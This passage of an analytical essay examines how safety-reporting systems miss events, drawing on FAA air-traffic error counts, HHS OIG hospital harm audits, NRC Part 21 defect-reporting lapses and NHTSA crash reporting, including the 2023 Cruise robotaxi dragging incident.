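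Controllers used ATSAP heavily. The program had received more than 41,000 reports by the end of 2011, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012). ATC Network's *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* reports that more than 60% of the 21,462 eligible staff had filed at least one. A report from Chicago led the FAA to issue a national order to correct a problem with how staff communicated that construction had shortened a runway.

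But about half of the reports of specific events concerned incidents missing from the official database. To protect the controller, the committees did not ask the facility about these incidents, so they could not verify them, and the facility's managers might never hear of them. The programme therefore gave the FAA a redundant trigger for learning about hazards but not for counting errors, and it would have done little to deter a manager who wanted a low count.

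Critics also worried that the programme could turn into an amnesty. One committee accepted a report about a controller who had watched a video player on duty. Another refused a facility's request to retrain a controller after a serious loss of separation, citing "a lack of performance history". The controller had been certified in that position for only eight days. The auditors wanted stricter criteria for accepting reports and better checks on the committees. They did not recommend ending the protection, without which the FAA would probably have lost many of the reports.

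### What a rise in errors means

The FAA recorded between 1,234 and 1,391 operational errors a year from fiscal 2006 to 2009. The number rose 53%, from 1,234 in 2009 to 1,887 in 2010, and was 1,895 in 2011. The FAA attributed the rise mostly to better reporting, especially through the new programme for controllers. Guzzetti (2012), in *The State of Aviation Safety and FAA's Oversight*, told Congress on the Inspector General's behalf that no evidence showed the programme was the main cause. Many of the programme's reports never entered the official count.

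A rise like this can mean that controllers made more errors, that the FAA detected more of them, or that it changed what it counted. The en-route centres had used automatic detection for years, so better detection is an unlikely explanation for the 39% rise in their errors, from 353 to 489. The DOT Office of Inspector General therefore concluded that part of the national rise was real. Another 147 of the extra errors came from Southern California, where the oversight office withdrew permission for aircraft to land closer together than normal and reclassified landings that had relied on it. This changed what the FAA counted, and the landings themselves may have been no different from those of the year before.

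Together these account for 283 of the 653 extra errors. The other 370 are much harder to interpret. Better replay tools had made errors easier to confirm, and the FAA had become stricter about controllers who failed to correct pilots when they repeated instructions incorrectly. Controllers may also have made more mistakes. The most serious errors rose from 37 in 2009 to 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011, which suggests that better reporting does not explain the whole increase. The regional offices and full-time detection cannot explain it, because both came in 2012.

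The 2004 increase at Dallas–Fort Worth is far easier to interpret. The count rose from 2 to 36 within a year, immediately after staff started to replay the recordings, and controllers are unlikely to have suddenly become many times worse at their jobs. An official who looked only at the totals might have rewarded the low count in the first half of the year and punished the increase in the second.

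Better detection can also distort a measure of risk. From 2011 the FAA tracked the number of high-risk events per 1,000 losses of separation. Its target was 20 or fewer, and it recorded 24.5 that year. If software adds thousands of minor losses to the total, this rate will fall even if the number of high-risk events stays the same.

The FAA expected to have a sound baseline by the end of fiscal 2014 and promised to evaluate the whole system by October 2015. Figures from 2013 and earlier, especially those for staffing, are therefore a poor guide to how well the system works in 2025–2026. One dispute from that time still matters for judging it. The FAA declined to add controllers' confidential reports to its official count, citing legal problems and incompatible data, and argued that the software already caught nearly everything. The DOT Office of Inspector General replied that it knew of no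 attempt to match the two sets of records, which would show how many of the errors controllers reported had also set off an alert.

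## Hospitals: measuring what the reporting system misses

Government investigators have done that kind of matching for American hospitals. They took cases of harm that doctors had found by reading patients' medical records, and asked each hospital whether its reporting system contained the same event. For patients discharged in October 2008, about 86% of the events were missing from the reporting systems. Hospitals most often explained that staff had not thought the event was reportable.

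US Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, requires hospitals to track harm to patients, analyse the causes and act on them. Hospitals usually do this with an incident reporting system, in which a nurse, doctor or therapist can file a report. Most of these reports stay inside the hospital, but a hospital is unlikely to notify an outside authority about an event that never entered its own system.

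### How the investigators found the harm

The main study is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a national audit by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The investigators randomly selected 785 of the 999,645 Medicare patients discharged from acute care hospitals in October 2008. They excluded five whose hospitals were already under investigation, which left 780 patients and 838 hospital stays. Because the selection was random, the sample did not depend on anyone having noticed that something went wrong.

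Nurses then screened the records with a modified version of the Global Trigger Tool, a method from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a nonprofit advisory group. The "triggers" are clues in a medical record that often accompany harm, such as a note about a fall or a dose of an antidote. When reviewers find a trigger, they read that part of the record closely, because the trigger alone doesn't show what happened. A doctor may give an antidote, for example, because the patient received too much of a drug or because the patient took an overdose at home.

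A case went to a second stage if the nurse found signs of harm, the billing data listed a diagnosis that the patient did not have on admission, or the patient was readmitted within 30 days. Physicians read the records of the 420 cases that met at least one of these conditions. They identified 128 adverse events, most of which prolonged the stay, caused permanent harm, required life-saving treatment or contributed to death. They also found 174 events that caused temporary harm and needed treatment, for a total of 302.

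HHS OIG described each event to the hospital where it happened, asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it, and requested documents as proof. Of 195 hospitals, 189 replied, about 293 events in total. Their systems had captured 40 of these events and missed 253, for an estimated capture rate of 13.7% (95% confidence interval, 10.0% to 18.4%).

Staff were no more likely to report serious events than minor ones. They had reported 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included a fatal case of septic shock and four deaths from excessive bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

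### Why staff did not report

Administrators classified each missed event for the investigators. They thought staff had probably not considered 62% of all events (about 72% of those missed) reportable. The remaining missed events, 25% of all events, were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported in this case.

The administrators gave several reasons why staff might not recognise an event as reportable. The most common were that nobody had made a perceptible error (12% of all events) and that the harm was an expected outcome or side effect (12%). In other cases the harm was slight, or the event was too common to stand out. Staff seem to have thought incident reports were for mistakes, so they might not file one when a patient bled badly after a correctly prescribed dose.

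Reporting rates for particular kinds of harm fit this explanation. Staff reported all five falls that injured a patient, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid and only 1 of 17 catheter-related events. A fall happens at a definite moment, and hospitals often train staff to report falls.

In principle, these hospitals had many redundant triggers, because several staff members would have seen each patient and any of them could have filed a report. This gave little protection against a common-cause failure, since they all had the same idea of what counted as an incident. Having several possible reporters may even have done some harm. Administrators suspected that, for the 25% of events that staff would normally have reported but had not, staff were short of time or had assumed that a colleague would file the report.

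If staff had reported every event in that 25%, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to 38%. More diligence alone would still have left most of the harm unreported, which makes this the best quantitative evidence that notification often fails at the recognition step.

The explanations are weaker evidence than the counts. They came from administrators who were guessing, about two years after the events, what other people had thought. Their reasons do not include fear of blame. It may have been rare, but "staff did not realise" is also a more comfortable answer for a hospital to give. Failure to recognise harm is a less convincing explanation in some other settings. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of its studies, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital. It is hard to believe that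 staff did not recognise those falls as harmful.

### What the 86% leaves out

The figure is not a rate of rule-breaking, because Medicare's rules did not define which events a hospital had to track or require it to use incident reports to track them. The reviewers also counted all harm from medical care, including harm that nobody could have prevented, and judged only 44% of the events from 2008 preventable. But administrators at the 34 hospitals that had captured at least one event said they expected staff to report any instance of harm, so the missing reports were failures by those hospitals' own standard. None of the 34, however, kept a list of the events that staff had to report.

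Some hospitals will have lost records in the two years before the investigators asked for them, and some may have withheld documents for fear of lawsuits. HHS OIG acknowledged that both problems could make its estimate of the capture rate too low. A hospital can also know about harm that is missing from its incident reports. Eighteen of the 34 administrators said they also learned of events through reviews of medical records.

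Record review also misses any harm that left no mark in the record. Classen and colleagues (2011) tested the Global Trigger Tool against other ways of detecting harm, including voluntary reports by staff, in 795 adult admissions to three hospitals. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), they identified 393 harm events, and reviewers using the tool found 354 of them, or 90%. The other methods therefore added at most 39 events that the tool had missed. This is a strong result for record review, but the 393 events are only those that at least one method found, so the comparison can't show how many events every method missed.

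### Estimating what nobody found

Two incomplete lists of the same events can give an estimate of the total, including events on neither list. The method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to count animals, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch.

Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. Staff at a hospital report 60 harm events in a year. Reviewers search the records for the same period and find 100, and 20 events appear on both lists. The reviewers have thus found 20 of the 60 reported events, or one third. If they are equally good at finding unreported events, their 100 must be one third of the total, which makes about 300 events:

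60 × 100 ÷ 20 = 300

Staff have reported 60 of the 300, or 20%. The two lists together contain 60 + 100 − 20 = 140 different events, so an estimated 160 are on neither.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 15 matches the total would be 400, and with 25 it would be 240. Reviewers therefore have to match descriptions carefully, because failing to notice that two of them refer to the same event makes the total too high.

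The calculation also assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that reviewers are no more likely to find an event that staff have reported than one they have not. In a hospital this is often false. A fall is easy for the nurse to recognise and for the reviewer to spot in the notes, whereas both may miss a slow build-up of fluid. When both sources favour the same events, the overlap is larger than chance would produce, and because the calculation divides by the overlap, it underestimates the total.

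Suppose that the hospital really had 400 events, 100 conspicuous and 300 subtle, and that the two sources are independent within each group. Staff report 40 of the conspicuous events. Reviewers also find 40, or 40%, so they find 16 of the 40 that staff reported. Staff report 20 of the subtle events and reviewers find 60, or 20%, so they find 4 of the 20 that staff reported. The hospital again has 60 reports, 100 events from the review and 20 matches, and it again calculates a total of 300. But the true total is 400, so staff have reported only 15% of the events.

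| | Reported by staff | Found by review | On both lists | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous events | 40 | 40 | 16 | 100 |
| Subtle events | 20 | 60 | 4 | 300 |
| All events | 60 | 100 | 20 | 400 |

Estimating each group separately would give the right answer here (40 × 40 ÷ 16 = 100 and 20 × 60 ÷ 4 = 300). In practice nobody knows all the features that make an event easy to find, so separating events by type usually removes only part of the error. The estimate can also be too high, because if staff mostly report equipment faults that never reach the medical record, the lists will overlap too little.

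The same problem affects the 2012 study. The investigators did not collect incident reports about harm that their reviewers had missed, so they could not estimate total harm this way. Their 40 captured events out of 293 correspond to the 20 out of 100 in the example. If staff and reviewers both tended to notice conspicuous harm, staff reported less than 14% of all harm. Lost paperwork has the opposite effect, and there is no good way to tell which effect was larger.

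### The 2025 follow-up

In July 2025 HHS OIG published a second study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Investigators traced harm to Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, again starting from a random sample and a two-stage review of records. A companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* give details of the survey.

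| | 2012 study | 2025 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found by reviewers | 302 | 299 |
| Events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | no such category | 16% |
| Systems that counted | incident reporting systems | incident reporting or other surveillance systems |
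| Time before hospitals were asked | about 2 years | about 5 years |

The second study includes a large group of events whose capture status nobody could establish, perhaps because five years had passed. The capture rate was 35% if hospitals had captured none of these events and 51% if they had captured all of them. The 37-point drop in missed harm, from 86% to 49%, therefore assumes that hospitals captured all of them. Even 35% is well above the 2012 study's 14%, so hospitals very probably did record a larger share of harm in 2018. HHS OIG says only that the change "suggests improvement".

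It is less clear that staff became better at reporting. The second study explicitly counted surveillance systems as well as incident reports, though the first had also accepted some specialised records, such as infection logs. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals found 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time patient monitoring, which can raise an alarm much as the FAA's software does. This suggests that much of the gain came from second triggers that did not depend on a nurse deciding to fill in a form.

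The reasons for missed events are harder to compare. In the 2025 study, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. The 62% in the 2012 study was a share of all events and covered a wider set of reasons, so the drop from 62 to 46 does not mean recognition improved. Recognition was still the main problem in 2018. Staff said their systems should have caught only 8% of the missed events.

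Training alone would probably not solve underreporting, because hospitals defined harm differently. They took their definitions from different lists kept by Medicare, the states and accreditation bodies, and the investigators found that an event reportable at one hospital might not be reportable at another.

### From the hospital to the authority

State rules required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 events among the 2008 patients, but hospitals reported only 3 events to the states. Hospitals' own systems had missed most of these 35 events, and HHS OIG concluded that hospitals had more likely failed to identify events than neglected to report known ones.

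That explanation is less complete for the 2018 data, because the investigators looked only at events that hospitals had captured. Hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 events to a state, to a national infection database that Medicare rules require them to use, or to both. They reported 5 of the 15. They reported 4 of the 9 infections required for the database but only 1 of the 8 events required by a state, and two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. The investigators counted "don't know" as not reported, so hospitals may have reported a few more.

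HHS OIG thought that confusion over the criteria had probably contributed. One hospital did not report an infection with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, because staff believed the patient already had it on admission. The investigators' physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. The error may have been honest, but it could also have benefited the hospital, because Medicare reduces payments for certain conditions that patients acquire in hospital. Medicare also penalises hospitals that do not report infections routinely, so hospitals have financial reasons both to report infections and to leave them out.

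The losses at the two steps compound. If hospitals captured events under a notification duty at the same rate as other harm, between 35% and 51%, and then reported a third of those, the authority would learn of roughly 12% to 17%. Fifteen events are far too few for a precise figure. Still, an independent check of reportability decisions could find captured but unreported events without a new detection system, because the hospital already has them on file.

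### Does counting make care safer?

Knowing how much harm the reports miss does not alone protect patients, and hospital inspectors have used this as a reason not to examine reporting systems closely. Most American hospitals qualify for Medicare through private accreditors. Their officials told the investigators in the first study that they look at what a hospital does with its information and pay little attention to how it collects it. They argued that hospitals gather data in many ways, that inspectors may lack the expertise to judge the methods, and that prescribing one method could discourage better ones.

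A fair amount of evidence supports their view. Only 5 of the 40 captured events in 2008 led to a change in policy or practice. Of the 48 captured events in 2018 with enough information to tell, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. The investigators estimated that 27% of Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018, so harm hardly fell while hospitals were recording a much larger share of it. Many other things changed in those ten years, and harm might otherwise have risen, but these figures don't strongly support the idea that better counting reduces harm.

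More reporting can also discourage future reports if hospitals don't act on it. Mark Graban, a management consultant, argues in Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) that staff often stay silent because they expect no result, even when they are not afraid. His article is commentary and offers no original measurements, but a nurse who has seen several reports go unanswered would have good reason to agree.

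The usual reply is that "you can't fix what you don't see", as the Betsy Lehman Center's *The Cost of Medical Error in Massachusetts* (2025) puts it. Incomplete reporting can also direct attention to the wrong problems. Administrators in the first study worried that hospitals would spend too much on preventing falls, which staff report, and too little on blood clots, which develop slowly and are easy to miss. The accreditors conceded that, under their approach, hardly anyone was checking the data hospitals used to guide their safety work.

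The objection is much stronger against asking staff for ever more reports than against auditing a sample. The investigators needed the records of only 780 patients, out of nearly a million, to estimate the national capture rate to within about four or five percentage points. A hospital could regularly review a small random sample without giving its nurses extra forms to fill in, and could then tell whether a fall in reports meant less harm or less reporting.

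In 2025 the inspector general recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) give part of this job to outside organisations, the Quality Improvement Organizations that Medicare already uses to help hospitals improve care. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), these organisations would help determine whether hospitals had captured and investigated harm events, and could take problems to a hospital's governing board. CMS agreed with this recommendation but took no position on another, that its inspectors give priority to the rule on tracking harm. The inspector general closed the recommendation about inspectors as unimplemented in November 2025, but still lists the one about outside organisations as open, with an update from CMS due on 8 October 2026.

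## Nuclear power: several people under one duty, and inspectors on site

Hospital administrators suspected that some staff had not reported harm because they assumed a colleague would. Under American nuclear law, every director and senior executive who learns of a defective safety part, at the plant or at the supplier, has a personal duty to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so assuming that a colleague will do it is a poor excuse. The NRC, which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, also stations inspectors at the plants. Even so, auditors found in 2011 that companies running more than a quarter of the country's reactors had not reported some defects, largely because NRC guidance implied that they didn't have to.

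### Three overlapping duties

Plants must report serious events by telephone within one to eight hours, depending on the event, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (50.72). Many of these events also require a detailed written report under the code's *Licensee event report system* (50.73).

A separate law, section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, covers defects in parts. The NRC set out the details in *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), which is Part 21 of its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations.

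| Duty | Trigger | Reporting clock | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone notice of an emergency (50.72) | The plant declares an emergency | Immediately after telling state or local agencies, and within 1 hour of the declaration | The company that holds the plant's licence |
| Telephone notice of other events (50.72) | Examples: an emergency departure from the plant's operating limits (1 hour), the start of a shutdown that those limits require (4 hours), serious degradation of the plant (8 hours) | 1, 4 or 8 hours from the occurrence | The licence holder |
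| Written event report (50.73) | Examples: a completed shutdown that the operating limits require, a condition that could have disabled a safety function | 60 days from discovery | The licence holder |
| Defect report (section 206 and Part 21) | Information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | "Immediately" in the statute. The rule allows 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to tell a director or executive, then 2 days for a first notice and 30 for a written one | Each director and responsible officer of a firm that builds, owns, operates or supplies the plant |

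Part 21 allows much more time than "immediately" suggests. It defines discovery as the completion of the document that first identifies the problem, so the 60-day evaluation period doesn't begin when an engineer has noticed a fault but not written it up. If the company takes the full 60 days to evaluate the fault and five working days to tell an executive, who waits another two days, the NRC learns of it about 69 days after discovery. A company that can't finish its evaluation in 60 days must send the NRC an interim report by then.

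The rules also cover how notices are delivered. In 1980, NRC's *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* described the basic arrangement, in which a dedicated telephone line connects the plant to a duty officer available 24 hours a day. If the line fails, the plant must use an ordinary telephone or any other method that will get through. A company that faxes a defect report should phone to check that it arrived. These precautions make it much less likely that a notice will sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Medicare did.

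One of the four-hour criteria works as a redundant trigger. A plant must telephone the NRC about any event related to health, safety or the environment if it plans a news release or is notifying another government agency. If a plant tells a state agency about a small spill of contaminated water, for example, it must also tell the NRC, even if nobody at the plant thought the spill met any other criterion.

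### Why "actual knowledge" matters

Section 206, now part of the U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022), applies to "any individual director, or responsible officer" of the firms involved. "Responsible officer" covers the president, a vice-president and anyone else with executive authority over the regulated work. Each director or responsible officer who obtains information about a defect must notify the NRC, "unless such person has actual knowledge that the Commission has been adequately informed".

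Suppose a vice-president at a supplier learns that a batch of electrical relays is faulty, and hears that the plant that found the fault is "dealing with the regulator". The law excuses her from notifying the NRC only if she actually knows that it has been informed. A reasonable belief is not enough, so she has to find out. The easiest way is to ask the plant for a copy of its notice. If the plant has not sent one, she must notify the NRC herself. The clause gives each person a reason to check on the others without making them all send the same report.

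Part 21 narrows the exception further by requiring the director or officer to actually know that somebody has notified the NRC in writing. A colleague's assurance that he telephoned the NRC is therefore not enough. Directors and officers may authorise somebody else to send the notice, but they remain responsible if that person does not send it.

The design has two important weaknesses. Directors have no duty to report until they obtain information about the defect, and inside a company that information usually comes from one evaluation. If the engineers wrongly conclude that a fault is harmless, the directors may never learn of the defect, however many of them there are. The personal penalty also applies only to someone who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give notice, which would be hard to prove against an executive who honestly misread the rule. The NRC can fine a licence holder without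 proving this.

Suppliers provide a more independent trigger, because they know their own designs and can see when the same fault appears at several customers. A supplier that can't judge whether a fault is dangerous must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it. Workers can also report directly to the NRC, which accepts collect calls and withholds callers' names as far as the law allows. Companies must display section 206 prominently on their premises, so staff have a chance to learn about the duty.

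### From the control room to the inspector

A hypothetical pump failure can illustrate how these duties fit together. An operator starts a cooling-water pump for a routine test at 2 a.m., and it stops after a few seconds. The plant's second pump works. The operator records the failure in the control room log and tells the shift manager, who is in charge of the plant overnight.

The shift manager has to decide whether to telephone the NRC. Under 50.72, the failure of one component generally does not count as a threat to a safety function if redundant equipment was available, so the manager does not call. If both pumps had been out of action, the manager would probably have had eight hours to report it.

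Staff then enter the failure in the plant's corrective action programme, which tracks problems until they are fixed. Licensing specialists review the entry and consider whether the plant must send the NRC a written report. It might have to, for example, if the pump had been unusable for longer than the operating limits allow. The specialists find that it had not, and mark the event as not reportable.

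A week later, mechanics open the pump and find that the manufacturer made its shaft from the wrong steel. The plant's other pump has a sound shaft, but the manufacturer may have sold defective shafts to another plant that has them in both pumps. Staff marked the failure "not reportable" after considering only its effect on their own plant. Someone now has to reopen that file, because Part 21 requires staff to consider whether the defect could create a substantial safety hazard.

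Spare equipment makes this mistake easier to make. A second pump keeps the reactor safe when the first fails, but it also keeps the failure below the threshold for an event report. Plants have redundant equipment for most safety functions, so the same type of defective part can fail at several plants without causing a reportable event at any of them.

An NRC resident inspector can catch an event that the plant fails to report. Resident inspectors work for the NRC but are stationed full-time at the plant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the plant to provide them with office space and gives them immediate, unfettered access to the site. An inspector can read the control room log the next morning without waiting for the plant to decide whether anything is reportable. This is a much closer independent check than the occasional visits a select agent laboratory gets, but it does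 not help if the inspector misreads the rule the same way the plant does.

### How one report displaced another

Some inspectors did misread it, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011). The problem began in 1991, when the NRC tried to reduce paperwork by amending Part 21 so that a plant could report a defect through the event reports it already had to file. The amended rule states that evaluating potential defects and "appropriate reporting" under the event rules satisfy the duty to report defects.

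This works well when a defect causes a reportable event, because one report can then cover both. But the NRC went further in its explanation of the amendment, stating that if an event was not reportable under the event rules, "the obligations of Part 21 are met by the evaluation". In 2000 the NRC added in its event reporting manual that the only defects reportable solely under Part 21 would involve "parts on the shelf", meaning uninstalled spares. On that reading, the plant with the defective shaft did not have to report the defect to the NRC, although section 206 covers any defect that *could* create a substantial hazard.

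Auditors and NRC staff looked for missing reports in several ways:

- NRC staff read event reports from December 2009 to September 2010 and found 24 that had implications under Part 21 but that plants had not reported under it.
- The auditors separately found 11 apparent cases from June 2009 to June 2010. NRC staff agreed with them on 5, and either disagreed or could not tell about the other 6.
- Four of the seven senior resident inspectors whom the auditors interviewed described plants that dropped the matter once they decided that an event was not reportable.
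- Companies running at least 28% of the country's reactors did not, as standard practice, report defects unless the event rules also required a report.

The 24 and the 11 can't be added together, because the two periods overlap and some cases may appear in both counts. In all of these cases, the plant had sent the NRC an event report, which must name the manufacturer and model of each failed component. The NRC therefore had most of the facts, even though nobody had flagged the defect as one that other plants might share. The worst gap is a defect that nobody flags and that causes no reportable event. The counts are little help in measuring it, because it would appear in neither kind of report.

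The auditors looked at the control room logs of three reactors for the last quarter of 2009. For every safety component failure that a plant reported, they found several that fell below the threshold for an event report. They did not establish how many of those failures came from defects. Three reactors are a small sample, but an audit of missing defect reports should probably start with the below-threshold failures in such logs.

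Defect reports from plants had also fallen, from about 40 in 1998 to fewer than ten in 2009, with a marked drop after 2001. That drop followed the 2000 manual more closely than the 1991 amendment, which is consistent with the manual having caused much of the decline in reporting. This is weak evidence, because reports had already fallen in 1999 and 2000 before recovering in 2001, and better manufacturing would also reduce the number of reports.

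Unclear rules are a better explanation here than ignorance. Plants differed in what they reported, and those that did not report could cite the NRC's own wording to justify it. They also had a motive to prefer the interpretation that meant less work, and it is unclear from the audit how much of the non-reporting was due to that motive and how much to the unclear rules.

The resident inspectors should have been an independent check, but they relied on the same guidance as the plants. One told the auditors that an event evaluation was enough to meet the plant's duty under Part 21. Another thought that Part 21 was more the supplier's responsibility than the plant's. This was a common-cause failure, in which the same few sentences misled both the plants and some of their inspectors. Older guidance from 1977 was still valid, but newer NRC staff seldom used it, partly because of its age and its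 awkward question-and-answer format. The NRC's standard inspection programme also did not require inspectors to check defect reporting. Senior resident inspectors knew of a procedure for doing so, but said the programme had no "hook" to prompt them to use it.

### A violation that nobody resolved

According to the audit, NRC inspectors found a potential violation of Part 21 at one plant, and two years later the agency still had not decided whether it was a violation. Regional staff had asked NRC managers to clarify the rule, and the managers replied that this was difficult because the existing wording had produced several interpretations. While the question remained open, the agency chose not to cite or fine plants for failing to report defects. It had imposed no civil penalty or significant enforcement action on a plant over defect reporting for at least eight years.

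This restraint was partly fair, since fining a company for following the regulator's published explanation would have been harsh. But it removed most of the pressure on plants to report, and left the NRC with no rulings that could have settled what Part 21 meant. The unclear rule and the weak enforcement probably sustained each other. In *Inspector General Faults NRC for Not Enforcing Safety Regulations* (2011), Dave Lochbaum, a critic writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, described the findings as serious gaps in enforcement.

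The auditors recommended that the NRC bring Part 21 fully into line with section 206, issue interim guidance quickly, correct the event manual, update the 1977 guidance and add defect reporting to the standard inspection programme. NRC managers said the audit would help clarify the rules, and chose not to submit formal comments.

Three of the five recommendations, including the revision of Part 21 and the interim guidance that was supposed to be quick, were still open in August 2014 (Dingbaum, 2014, *Status of Recommendations*). Some remained open in April 2017, when Ordaz (2017, *Status of Recommendations*) sent the auditors another update. The NRC Office of the Inspector General closed the last three after the agency responded in April 2018, seven years after the audit (*Status of Recommendations*). It based this decision on its analysis of the response, which is weaker evidence of better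 reporting than a new search for missing defect reports would have been.

The NRC has since moved to a third revision of the event manual, and by 2024 it had drafted a fourth. But the clause from 1991 is still in the June 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations. The NRC amended that section in March 2026, and the clause now also covers plants licensed under Part 53, a new framework for commercial reactors. An engineer who read only the rule could still reach the same conclusion that the plants reached before 2011, although the word "appropriate" leaves room for the stricter interpretation and better guidance can correct a misreading without a change to the rule. A resident inspector's reassurance would not protect the company, because Part 21 generally treats only written interpretations by the NRC's General Counsel as binding on the agency.

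### Is the telephone call a duplicate?

The nuclear industry has since tried to remove another overlap. In August 2018 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to abolish all telephone notices for events short of an emergency. According to the NRC's summary of the petition, the institute called these notices "duplicative" because resident inspectors hear about the events anyway. In later slides, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2020) adds that plants tell the inspectors before making the call.

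NRC staff warned that dropping some of the notices could make the agency less aware of significant events, make those events less visible to the public, and leave resident inspectors with the job of passing on the information. In July 2021 the Commission let the staff draft a rule, but told them not to shift that work to the inspectors, and to stop if the change would unacceptably weaken the agency's awareness of events.

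Furstenau (2024), in *Proposed Rule*, asked the Commission to approve a narrower version that would remove six of the telephone criteria, including those covering news releases and other agencies, conditions that could have disabled a safety function, and major losses of emergency communications. The staff argued that some of these events were not important to safety, and that others needed no prompt action or were ones the NRC would learn about through inspections and written reports. They estimated that the change would save the industry and the NRC a combined net $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the life of the rule, depending on the discount rate.

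The case for the change is reasonable for events that nobody at headquarters would act on that day. But an inspector is a redundant trigger only while the plant also has to call. Without that requirement, the inspector would be the only quick route to the NRC for some events, and a misjudgement by the inspector could delay the news by weeks. Furstenau accepted that headquarters and the public would learn of certain events later. The NRC now usually posts telephone notices on its website by the next business day.

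One NRC employee formally objected that the proposal would shift work to the inspectors despite the Commission's instruction. Another suggested keeping three of the six criteria but giving plants more than eight hours to report, which would have reduced the burden and kept the second route. That employee also wanted to keep the criterion on lost emergency communications, or at least to ask the states first how removing it might affect their ability to protect the public. Since the proposal would save only a few million dollars, the second employee's approach seems better. All six criteria were still in the rule in July 2026.

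The NRC proposed a much larger overhaul of reactor licensing that month. None of the 17 main provisions listed in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) concerns event notification, but one would let the agency stop overseeing some suppliers "when appropriate". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes this as part of an optional set of quality rules, and reports that the NRC hopes to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Suppliers' directors would keep their personal duty under section 206, which the proposal cannot repeal, but the NRC would have fewer chances to discover a breach.

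## Automated cars: crash reports from Cruise and Tesla

The nuclear industry wants to stop sending notices that it considers duplicates, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has already made a similar cut. Until June 2025, if one company made a driverless car and another operated it, both had to report a crash. Now one report is usually enough. A 2023 crash involving the robotaxi company Cruise helps to show why a second account can be useful. Cruise briefed several agencies about the crash, and they did not all learn the same thing.

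### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to the carmakers, equipment and software makers, and operators it names. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed at the same time but require the human driver to stay fully engaged.

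A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and its end. A system that hands control back to the driver two seconds before impact is therefore still covered. The deadlines depend on the technology and the harm:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
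| A vehicle towed away | 5 calendar days | Not reportable on this ground |
| Only property damage, if above $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something | 15th of the following month | Not reportable |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives "notice", which the order defines very broadly. Notice can come from the vehicle's own data, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit, and it counts even if the company has not verified the facts. Outsiders can therefore start the time limit, and the company has little room to wait until it finishes an investigation. If its information is incomplete, it has to send what it has and update the report later.

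The definition matters especially for a carmaker such as Tesla, which sells Level 2 systems to private drivers and so rarely has staff at the scene of a crash. In an invented example, a customer's car sends its maker crash data on 3 March, but nobody reads the data until 1 June, and the company reports the crash on 3 June. Under the order, the deadline runs from the day the company received the data, so the report was due on 8 March and is 87 days late, even though the company filed it two days after somebody read the data.

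When a crash report arrives late, a regulator can usually tell from the date of the crash, but an incomplete report that arrives on time is harder to spot.

### What Cruise knew

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph.

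In January 2024, Cruise filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's response to the crash, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. But the car then dragged the pedestrian because its software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. An attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

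The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They interviewed no regulators, and their clients were Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM). Their timeline is fairly reliable because much of it comes from messages sent at the time, but their conclusions about motives deserve more caution.

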